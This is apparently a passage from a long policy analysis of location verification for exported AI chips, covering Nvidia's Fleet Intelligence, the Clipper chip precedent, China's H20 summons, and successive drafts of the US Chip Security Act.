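| Zero-knowledge proof | The readings behind the answer | The answer, and which chips it covers | The regulator |

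A coarse answer can still reveal roughly where a chip is and the minimum number of working chips its owner has. If a landmark receives a reply in 2 ms, its operator knows that the chip is within 200 km by fibre, even if the operator tells the regulator only that the chip is outside China. 50,000 separate passes from one owner show that it has at least 50,000 working chips.

O'Gara and colleagues recommend that chips disclose information only with the owner's knowledge and consent. Consent means less when an export licence depends on it than it does in a voluntary scheme. Under such a licence, an owner who declined to release a location report could expect an inspection.

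Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a working example of the open-source approach. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program on the server is open source and only reads data, but it sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. An operator can therefore check what the program collects, but must trust Nvidia about what happens to the data afterwards. O'Gara and colleagues write that chip makers have reasons to limit what they publish, since too much detail could help someone steal a chip's design or bypass its security. They suggest publishing only how the reporting mechanism works.

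A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. To show that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations, the owner would privately add up signed readings from its chips, then compute a proof that every reading carried a valid signature and that the total was below the limit. The regulator could check the proof without seeing any of the readings. FlexHEG's certificates would offer similar privacy but rely on sealed hardware instead of mathematics. Neither method corrects a faulty meter or exposes chips that the owner left out. To detect omitted chips, the regulator would still need a registry, which reveals how many chips the owner has.

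A regulator can also undo the privacy by asking repeated questions. If it could choose a new limit each time, every answer could halve the range of possible totals. After ten questions, it would know the total to within about 10²³ operations. The rules therefore have to fix the questions in advance.

### From checking locations to checking customers

Critics also fear that a narrow check will grow into wider monitoring, and Nvidia's recent conduct gives them some support. The company introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as an optional tool for managing GPUs. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the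 United States to use Fleet Intelligence, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will use the tool to verify the identity and location of hardware during BIS inspections.

More operators now have to use the software, and it has changed from a maintenance tool into an enforcement tool. Nothing in these reports suggests that it collects more data than before.

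Nvidia has also started to ask about its customers' customers. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported that it had required foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue from outside China. Nvidia would check this in a provider's accounts rather than on its chips, so it could have set the same condition without any monitoring software. But the requirement illustrates why narrow checks tend to grow. A location check cannot show that a Chinese company is renting a chip in Malaysia, so officials who want to prevent this will ask for more information.

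The chip maker may have its own commercial uses for the data. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have breached Nvidia's terms of service by buying large numbers of its gaming GPUs to train AI models. Even if governments required monitoring for national security, it could also help Nvidia to stop this practice and steer those customers towards its more expensive data-centre chips.

To prevent such growth, O'Gara and colleagues would exempt gaming GPUs, define in law who may see which data, and allow owners to challenge decisions in court. They also recommend reviewing the rules at least once a year, partly because developers may one day be able to train dangerous models on cheap hardware. A review prompted by that worry would more likely widen the monitoring than narrow it. Another of their proposals, a technical safeguard, would be harder to set aside. Chips would reject any update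 to the mechanism unless several countries had approved it.

### The Clipper chip

Opponents of mandated access often cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed and the government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls, but the government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two federal agencies. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves, use them to recover the key for a call, and listen in. Cryptographers call this arrangement key escrow.

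The scheme required each phone to send a block of data that investigators would need for decryption, and the receiving chip checked that the block was present and valid. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could replace this block with a useless one that still passed the check. The check relied on a code of only 16 bits, so a computer could find a passing block by trying tens of thousands of random ones. The user's calls would then be strongly encrypted, and the government could not decrypt them.

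Clipper also failed commercially. The encryption algorithm was classified, so outsiders could not properly assess it, and privacy advocates campaigned against the whole idea. O'Gara and colleagues report that the chips were never widely adopted. CSIS says, without giving figures, that American companies lost business as European and Asian firms offered alternatives they advertised as more private.

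A signed location report puts a chip's owner at much less risk than an escrowed key would. Anyone who stole Clipper's escrowed keys could have decrypted people's calls, including calls recorded earlier. A landmark server holds only a chip's public key, which can check signatures but cannot decrypt data. Someone who broke into the server could learn where the chips were, but not read the models or data on them. CAIS Action Fund makes the same distinction, and adds that a location check would need no new hardware and would operate openly, whereas Clipper was a classified programme.

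The comparison with the Clipper chip fits other forms of on-chip governance better. A guarantee processor might read the chip's memory, which holds a company's models, so a flaw in it could expose secrets on the same scale as a breach of Clipper's key escrow. An operating licence reveals much less, but it lets whoever holds the issuer's key halt the chip's work.

Blaze's discovery also bears on location checks, because it showed that some users could evade a control that still burdened everyone else. Hoefer predicts the same outcome for chip tracking, with law-abiding companies paying for the system and dealing with false alarms while experienced smugglers evade it. He would rather officials vetted customers and watched resellers more closely. But those methods also have a poor record. The Malaysian shell company passed an inspection before it moved its 2,400 chips.

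### Nvidia's statement of August 2025

The best-known version of the security objection is Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote it in August 2025, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Reber had to satisfy both Chinese regulators, who suspected that Nvidia's chips already contained hidden controls, and some American politicians, who wanted to require controls in future chips. Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

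Reber denied that Nvidia's GPUs contained any backdoor or kill switch and argued that they never should. He called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and noted that the company's GPUs are in MRI machines and air-traffic radar as well as data centres. He wrote that governments and industry worked together to remove the risk when researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in CPUs, and that it would make no sense for the law now to demand new vulnerabilities. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

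The parking brake is a fair analogy for an operating licence. Reber's warning about single points of failure also applies to licences, since the loss of the issuer's key could permanently disable every chip that depended on it. His argument is much weaker against a location check, which cannot stop a chip from working and adds only a modest amount of code for hackers to attack. Reber mentions location in the post only to reject a comparison between hardware controls and the "find my phone" feature on smartphones, which he says is different because it is optional and the user controls it.

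CAIS Action Fund has used this passage against Nvidia, quoting the company as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors" and arguing that a location check would be such a feature. But the quotation leaves out "optional", which comes just before "software features" in Reber's post. A check required by US law would not be optional, even if owners installed the software themselves and could see everything it sent.

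Nvidia has since weakened this distinction. Reber defended monitoring software that works "with the user's knowledge and consent". Neocloud operators outside the United States will still know that Fleet Intelligence is running, but Nvidia no longer treats their consent as necessary. TechRadar notes that Nvidia has not disclosed what penalty an operator would face for refusing.

Outsiders also have few ways to check Reber's denial. Most of Nvidia's firmware is closed, and Gu and colleagues could not explain some of the values they read from an H100's control registers. Nvidia signs all the firmware, so it could add a disabling function in a future update, although owners could decline to install it. None of this is evidence of a backdoor, but a buyer has to trust Nvidia's intentions and the laws that Nvidia must obey, because the hardware provides no independent proof that there isn't one.

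### The H20 dispute

For Chinese buyers, those laws are American. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip, weeks after the US government agreed to let sales resume. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates a statement by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC said that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems and that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "already mature".

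The statement contained no technical evidence, such as suspicious code, recorded network traffic or test results from an H20. A technology can also be mature without being present in a particular chip. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the CAC asked Nvidia for explanations and proof, which left the company to disprove the allegation. Chinese commentators in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) were more careful, saying that the risks would deal a huge blow to Nvidia's global business if validated.

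Chinese owners could have guarded against much of the alleged danger themselves. A signal-delay check and a remote shutdown command both need a network connection, so an owner could disconnect the H20s from outside networks or block any traffic it did not recognise. Neither step would protect against a hidden timer, but nobody had produced evidence of one.

Geopolitechs considers the American proposals for location checks the key reason for the summons. The Trump administration had recommended exploring such checks in its AI Action Plan a week earlier. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security had also warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested that people in key confidential positions use Chinese-made chips instead. The location bill had not passed, but proposing it was enough to make Chinese officials suspicious of chips already on sale.

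The summons was not itself a penalty, and any fine on the company that followed could have been at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a small sum for Nvidia. A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023 and announced less than two months later that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. The CAC had not opened a review of Nvidia when Geopolitechs published its account.

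Beijing discouraged purchases anyway. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks, advising against using the H20, most strongly for government or national-security work. The report relied on unnamed sources, and some of the notices may have gone out before the summons.

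### Whether buyers will switch suppliers

CSIS treats the H20 dispute as an early example of what embedded security features could cost American companies. It predicts that customers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe will look for alternatives, and that suppliers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit because buyers see them as more neutral. It draws a parallel with Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because of US control through its embedded software.

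China's response is weak evidence of how those customers would behave. The Chinese government had other reasons to discourage purchases of the H20, including its support for domestic chip makers. American officials had also said publicly that the H20 was not an advanced chip and that selling it would help curb Huawei's growth. Geopolitechs says these remarks made people in China more sceptical of the chip. The scale of the smuggling suggests that many Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia's chips.

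The F-35 is a better comparison, since the countries involved are American allies, but cost also influenced their decisions, and they could choose another advanced fighter. An AI company that wants to avoid American chips has fewer options. AMD and Intel are subject to the same US laws as Nvidia, and CAIS Action Fund notes that China cannot currently make enough chips to meet global demand. The European and Israeli suppliers that CSIS has in mind would first have to offer comparable products. Buyers are therefore unlikely to abandon American chips in large numbers over the next year or two, but a government planning its data centres for the 2030s might well pay to develop another source.

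The little direct evidence from the market suggests that buyers care more about getting chips than about being monitored. Martin interviewed Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems from a base in Malaysia. Rudometkin complained that the November 2026 export rules could delay honest customers and end up "vilifying an entire region". He had no such complaint about Fleet Intelligence, and said his company would adopt it if that helped his customers get approval for GPUs.

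However, Rudometkin is only one American reseller, and a foreign ministry might see the matter differently. Udinmwen quotes a warning that Nvidia's new conditions would "definitely hurt business", but the warning was about the limit on Chinese revenue, not monitoring. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs, probably around 1% of the world's AI computing power or less, when Nvidia made it compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Operators may have stayed away because they disliked the monitoring, or because the tool was new and they already had their own, so the low uptake is weak evidence of how they view monitoring.

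### Whether verification would loosen export rules

CAIS Action Fund argues that verification would help American exporters. Without it, Washington has to choose between restricting sales to any country where smugglers operate, which encourages other countries to invest in Chinese technology, and accepting that many chips will reach China. If officials could check where chips were, they could allow more sales to trusted partners. On this view, a buyer in Malaysia has to compare a chip that reports its location with one that needs an export licence, and may be unable to buy one with neither condition.

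Events so far do not support this. BIS imposed licence requirements on Malaysia and four other countries in November 2026, although Nvidia already offered a tool that could report on its chips. But few operators used the tool, and Nvidia had not yet made it compulsory, so this was not a fair test. A better test would be whether BIS now approves licences faster for operators that have installed the tool. Rudometkin hoped for faster approvals but did not say that the government had offered them.

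A location check could at most let officials relax the rules that exist because they do not know where chips are. For officials to relax the remote-access rule too, operators would have to disclose who their customers are, and perhaps what those customers run. Buyers who want looser controls may therefore have to accept more surveillance.

CSIS would make verification voluntary. Companies that agreed to it would get chips under simpler conditions, and the government would reserve penalties for persistent offenders. This would ease the objection that Washington is imposing controls on foreign owners. But smugglers would not volunteer, so officials would have to examine companies outside the scheme more closely. If that made chips much harder for those companies to get, they would have little real choice about joining.

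### Who controls the verifier

The strength of these objections depends largely on who receives the reports and decides how to respond to a failed check. For now, that is mainly Nvidia. The company understands its own chips and already has contracts with their buyers, many of whom would rather deal with a supplier than with a foreign government. But it also earns money from every chip it sells. CAIS Action Fund quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable".

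Members of Congress voiced similar doubts in December 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified about how its chips were reaching China. According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the company had probably had controls fit for a maker of video-game chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said testimony from Huang and Nvidia's general counsel had badly damaged the company's credibility. Huang told senators that Nvidia was strengthening its defences. These were opinions, not findings of wrongdoing, but a verifier will struggle to reassure anyone if its own government doubts it.

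A US agency would have no sales to protect and could investigate failures with legal powers that Nvidia lacks. Foreign owners would trust it less, because it would belong to the government that might want to restrict their chips. It would also have a record of where other countries' data centres are, which would interest American intelligence services even if Congress had authorised the collection only for export enforcement.

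Sharing control between several governments would address this fear if their interests differed. Clipper's designers split each key between two US government agencies, which gave foreigners no protection. O'Gara and colleagues propose joint approval of updates, which would prevent the US government from widening the monitoring on its own. Giving several governments the reports would be riskier, because each additional recipient could leak or misuse them. An agreement could instead let many countries approve the rules while sending the data to only one.

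The country that hosts the data centre is a natural candidate for that role. A Malaysian agency could run the landmark servers, check the chips in Kuala Lumpur and send BIS only a pass or a fail for each one. Malaysia would keep the detailed records, and its data centres would answer to their own government. BIS would have to trust the Malaysian agency to report failures, even when an investigation might drive investors away. BIS could ask for occasional joint inspections to check the results. These would give American officials some access to the sites but no continuous record of activity there.

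## What Nvidia has deployed and what US law would require

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a working verifier for exported AI chips. Nvidia built it to help data-centre operators keep their GPUs running well, and now wants it to serve US export officials too. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to show, with software like Nvidia's or by other means, that their chips had not gone to China.

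### What Fleet Intelligence collects

An operator installs a small program, which Nvidia calls an agent, on every server that holds GPUs. The agent reads each GPU's power draw, temperature, utilisation and memory bandwidth, and records memory errors and faults on the links between GPUs. It also collects data on the rest of the server and its network connections. The power readings capture short spikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. The agent sends all this data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the operator sees the results on a dashboard in near real time.

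Nvidia says the agent collects only data about the machine. Operators can check this by reading the source code or having the agent write a sample of its output to a local file. Nvidia also gathers anonymous fault data from all its customers and plans to use it to predict failures.

Data about a machine can still reveal what it is doing. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised training runs from similar basic readings. Nothing in Nvidia's description suggests that the company classifies workloads this way, but an agency looking for undeclared training would find most of the data it needed already in Nvidia's cloud.

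It would also have to ask whether the readings were true. The agent runs on a server that the operator controls, and anyone who can read its source code can write a program that imitates it and sends invented temperatures. As Nvidia describes the service, the GPU signs only its attestation evidence. That evidence would be much harder to fake, but the service does not collect it from Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200. For those chips, Nvidia has to rely on what the operator's server reports.

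### How Nvidia works out where a chip is

Nvidia's technical description of the service does not describe a method for locating a GPU. It mentions "compute zones", which are groups of servers that an operator has enrolled at the same physical or cloud site. A zone could be a label that the operator chooses when enrolling the servers, so the mention of zones does not establish that the software can detect where the hardware is, although Tom's Hardware interpreted it that way.

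Some evidence suggests that Nvidia also uses latency to locate chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system infers location from server telemetry and communications latency, which fits The Decoder's earlier account of a latency method at Nvidia. The company's attestation service also logs the IP address behind each request, so Nvidia probably has both latency and IP address data for its newer chips. How it combines them is unknown, since TecnoAndroid notes that the company has not explained how it will verify location during audits.

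If the agent on the server, rather than the GPU itself, answered the timed messages, an operator could leave the server in Kuala Lumpur, send its GPUs to Shenzhen and still pass the location check. The timing servers would also have to be close by, because a reply that takes 30 ms could have come from up to 3,000 km away over a direct fibre. A timing server in Kuala Lumpur that received such a reply could not rule out that the GPU was in southern China.

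### From an optional tool to a requirement

In December 2025, Nvidia presented the software as optional for customers to install. Tom's Hardware pointed out at the time that this limited its value against smugglers, who would not install it. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Early users, including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN, volunteered, so their experience reveals little about how the tool performs when an operator wants to deceive it.

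Nvidia opened the service to all data-centre customers in May 2026. In October it was still playing down chip diversion. Infobae reports that it avoided *MIT Technology Review*'s questions and sent a statement saying that the diversion uncovered by authorities and the press was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's database, in which the alleged cases add up to roughly a seventh of China's total, though courts have not ruled on most of them.

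On 30 November Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the purpose is to verify which chips these providers have, and where, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there. It has given no start date.

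The requirement covers only companies whose business is renting out AI chips. A university, a manufacturer or a shell company posing as either could still buy GPUs without running the agent. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but Megaspeed alone reportedly imported 136,000. Nvidia's figure also includes chips in both low-risk and high-risk countries, so it doesn't show how many of the chips most likely to go missing are monitored.

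### Which chips and checks the Chip Security Act covers

Nvidia can change or drop its own requirement at any time, whereas a law would be harder to drop and would also bind Nvidia's competitors. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025, and a House version followed a week later. The Senate bill would require the Commerce Secretary, within 180 days of enactment, to mandate location verification on every covered chip before export.

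The House Foreign Affairs Committee rewrote the bill and approved the new text on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Its sponsor, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, said in a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback. In June he offered a further revision as an addition to the annual defence bill, which appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It accepts four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

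- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a company that it can account for all its chips
- ping-based location checks through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- any other mechanism that the Secretary finds can show, with significant confidence, that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

The company statements, which the bill calls "attestations", are legal assurances, not signed reports from a chip. An American company or its subsidiary can give one if Commerce finds that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Other companies can give one if Commerce considers them reliable. Microsoft could therefore probably use a statement to cover a data centre in Malaysia, while a new local company there might have to accept audits or pings. The June text expressly lets Commerce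 set different requirements for different regions and companies.

Audits are the weakest of these options as drafted. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, which gives an owner time to move the evidence. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection doesn't depend on it. The Malaysian smuggler who kept 2,400 chips in place until the inspectors had left would have passed a scheduled audit. Commerce could fix this by requiring in its regulations that audits happen at short notice.

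The bill defines the covered chips by their codes on the export-control list, which also include computers that contain them. The June text narrows this to products designed or marketed for data centres, and excludes CPUs and most network switch chips. The May 2025 text had no such limit, so it would have covered consumer graphics cards powerful enough to need an export licence. The June text exempts chips inside the United States, even though smugglers could buy them there.

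### How the requirements changed

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification on every covered chip | A mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern | The same, so far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What exporters must report | Credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has the wrong user or has suffered tampering | Any failure of the mechanism to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | The same, but only if Commerce chooses to include the duty |
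| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Adoption of stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

Industry pressure may have lengthened the deadlines, as Rehman assumes, but the change came early. Huizenga proposed a one-year deadline in August 2025, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, when he tried to attach the Act to the previous year's defence bill. A July 2025 draft, also published by the House, already allowed audits, certifications and pings.

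If the June timetable became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September and have a final rule by the end of the year. Stronger mechanisms might never become compulsory, or might not do so until the end of 2030 if Commerce used all the time allowed.

The deadlines grew longer, but the reporting duty also became broader. Under the May 2025 text, an exporter had to report only when it obtained credible information that something was wrong. A chip that stopped responding would not clearly have met that test, since it might only have lost its connection. Under the March 2026 text, the exporter would have to report any chip that the mechanism could not clear, including one that had stopped responding, after a reasonable time for repairs. This is a considerable improvement, because diverted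 chips are much more likely to stop responding than to respond from Shenzhen. The June revision made this provision optional.

The later texts narrow what must be reported. The May 2025 version required a report of any move away from the licensed location or to another user. The later ones focus on destinations of concern, which the June text defines as countries under a US arms embargo and any others that the Secretary adds. A company that quietly resold its chips to a neighbour in Kuala Lumpur might not trigger a report, although such a resale is often the first step towards smuggling. The narrower scope makes pings easier to use, because a landmark only has to show that a chip is outside China and the other listed countries.

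A location check also works better with a registry, but under every version of the Act the Secretary of Commerce "may", rather than must, keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman would make the record compulsory. The June revision would let Commerce demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or guarding the chips, whereas the 2025 text covered only licence holders. But it would also let the Secretary waive the Act's requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if they put American chips at an undue disadvantage against foreign ones and certain other conditions hold.

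### The clause on kill switches

The May 2025 text would have required Commerce to study ways to verify workloads and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposed the bill, interpreted the quoted phrase as covering reduced performance or a kill switch. The June revision drops both items from the study list but keeps a catch-all for "any other method".

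It also provides, as a safeguard, that nothing in the Act may be construed to direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) On a literal reading, the Act does not order Commerce to require kill switches, but it does not ban them either, so CAIS Action Fund overstates the clause's effect when it says that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". A neighbouring clause preserves any other enforcement powers the Secretary has under export law. The wording would therefore give some reassurance to a foreign buyer who feared a kill switch, but it would not guarantee that none will be required.

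Under a similar clause, the Act does not direct Commerce to mandate any location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. Any ping system would therefore probably have to run on the security processors and keys already in the chips, with their current weaknesses. Guarantee processors and tamper-responding enclosures would require another law or voluntary action by chip makers.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

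Support for the bill grew in November, as Congress scrutinised Nvidia's sales and its customer Megaspeed more closely. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe bipartisan criticism of how the administration had policed chip sales to China, and a push for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

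Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed. Eastland reported on 4 December that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the package, along with two bills restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. Her sources said the bills had changed little. Congress had not yet released the final text, so it was unclear whether the reporting duty was compulsory, as in March, or optional, as in June.

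The Act was not yet law at that point, but its prospects were good. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and the chip measures had survived the stage when the two chambers reconcile their versions and the White House usually lobbies for final changes. At the same stage a year earlier, Nvidia had led a lobbying campaign, with White House backing, that removed a similar measure giving American buyers first claim on AI chips.

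All drafts of the Act since July 2025 would let exporters comply by using audits instead of tags. Politicians have sometimes described the Act as stronger than that. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs it, said that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

### Whether location checks are feasible

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's account of the interview. He added that they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

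Foster's account is second-hand, and he wants the bill to pass. CAIS Action Fund states as fact that Nvidia agrees it can implement software-based location verification, which is more than the public record supports. Still, Nvidia's conduct fits Foster's account. Eight months after the association's objection, the company announced that foreign customers would have to use a tool that it says can verify where their chips are.

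The two sides may also be talking about different things. Engineers have shown that an H100 can answer timed messages, but the association could truthfully reply that nobody has published a large-scale trial of such a system against owners trying to beat it. "Untested" is thus a fair description of how well pings would catch smugglers, but "infeasible" is much harder to defend because audits already exist and the bill accepts them. Both the 2025 and 2026 texts also limit the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act takes effect, so Commerce could not lawfully demand something that did not work.

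### What the checks would cost

Pings are the cheapest of the accepted mechanisms, according to a September 2026 comparison by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Infobae reports this finding from *MIT Technology Review* and gives no figures. The magazine also considers pings the hardest option to evade. Avellar and Grunewald are more cautious. They rate delay checks and on-site inspections as equally and highly effective, but agree that inspections take more labour and money.

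The ranking is plausible, since the same landmark can check a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is $2.50 to $12.50 per chip if it covers a million exported chips. For a country with a single data centre, an occasional visit might well be cheaper than a new landmark. The price of a ping also excludes the cost of finding out why a chip failed to respond, which may require the inspection that the ping was meant to replace.

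The government has budgeted for little of that work. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would require ten more employees at BIS, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The new staff would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. Ten people could hardly audit data centres around the world as well, so most of the checking would fall to exporters or hired auditors. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors. The estimate also leaves out most of what exporters would spend, because the budget office does not count export licence conditions as a new burden on business.

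### What tracking would catch

The Malaysian case, in which an audit failed, is a useful test of the other mechanisms. A written assurance from the shell company should not have counted, unless Commerce had wrongly judged it reliable. Pings would have worked better, because the 2,400 chips would have responded from Malaysia while installed there, then all stopped responding within a few days. Under the March text, the exporter would have had to report this after allowing time for repairs. The chips might have been in China by then, but officials would have known within weeks which buyer to investigate and could have stopped its next order.

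Tracking would do much less about chips that have already been smuggled. Their owners will not install Nvidia's agent, and the Act's requirement applies to chips when they are exported or transferred. If it took effect at the end of 2027, it would not cover the stock of smuggled chips that Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025, or any chips smuggled in the following two years. The June text lets Commerce verify the location of chips that have already left the country, but only where people are still willing to answer its questions. Nvidia's requirement may do more for older chips held by honest providers, because it applies to the provider rather than to each new shipment.

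No version of the bill sets a deadline for each chip's first reply, so Commerce would have to set one by regulation to catch chips diverted in transit.

The Megaspeed investigation is an example of how officials find diversion without such tools. According to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity in 2024, then inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive in 2025. By June 2025 Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. With regular signed reports from each GPU, officials could have learned much sooner how many of the company's chips were running at their declared sites, but not where the others were or whether anyone had broken the law.

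Location data could also make it harder for exporters to claim they didn't know about diversion. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable when a reseller diverts their chips, unless they knew of the plan. But under BIS guidance, warning signs create a duty to ask questions, and exporters may not deliberately avoid information. A thousand chips that stopped reporting soon after installation would be a warning sign in Nvidia's own database. If prosecutors agreed, the company would have a strong reason to follow up failed checks itself, which might matter more than the ten extra officials.

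### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

None of this would catch a Chinese company that rents GPUs in Malaysia. BIS's remote-access rule extends licence requirements to data centres that serve such customers. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid.

eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* presents Nvidia's tracking requirement as a way to apply this rule worldwide. It can do only part of the job. Reliable location reports would show how many GPUs a provider runs, and hence how much computing it has to sell. The names of the customers are in the provider's accounts. Avellar and Grunewald, writing before the rule, proposed audits of how much computing a provider supplies to each customer. If a provider ran 10,000 GPUs but its records accounted for customers on only 6,000, an auditor would know to ask about the rest. They rate such audits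 as moderately effective, and rate a simpler check, comparing a customer's declared use with its known line of business, as low.

Honestly kept records would not settle the matter either, because a Chinese developer could rent through a company in Singapore whose ownership it had concealed, much as smugglers buy through shell companies. Avellar and Grunewald recommend software that searches corporate filings for hidden links to restricted companies, but they consider it suitable for screening before a sale, not for continuous monitoring. A cloud customer can get a new owner or sublet its computing long after it passes the screening.

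The rule on renting may also need firmer legal backing. CBS News reports that Nvidia supports legislation to give the rule explicit authority. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the two bills accompanying the Chip Security Act, contains provisions on remote access. If location checks make smuggling riskier, Chinese developers will have more reason to rent, so the value of those checks will depend partly on how well BIS can enforce the rule.
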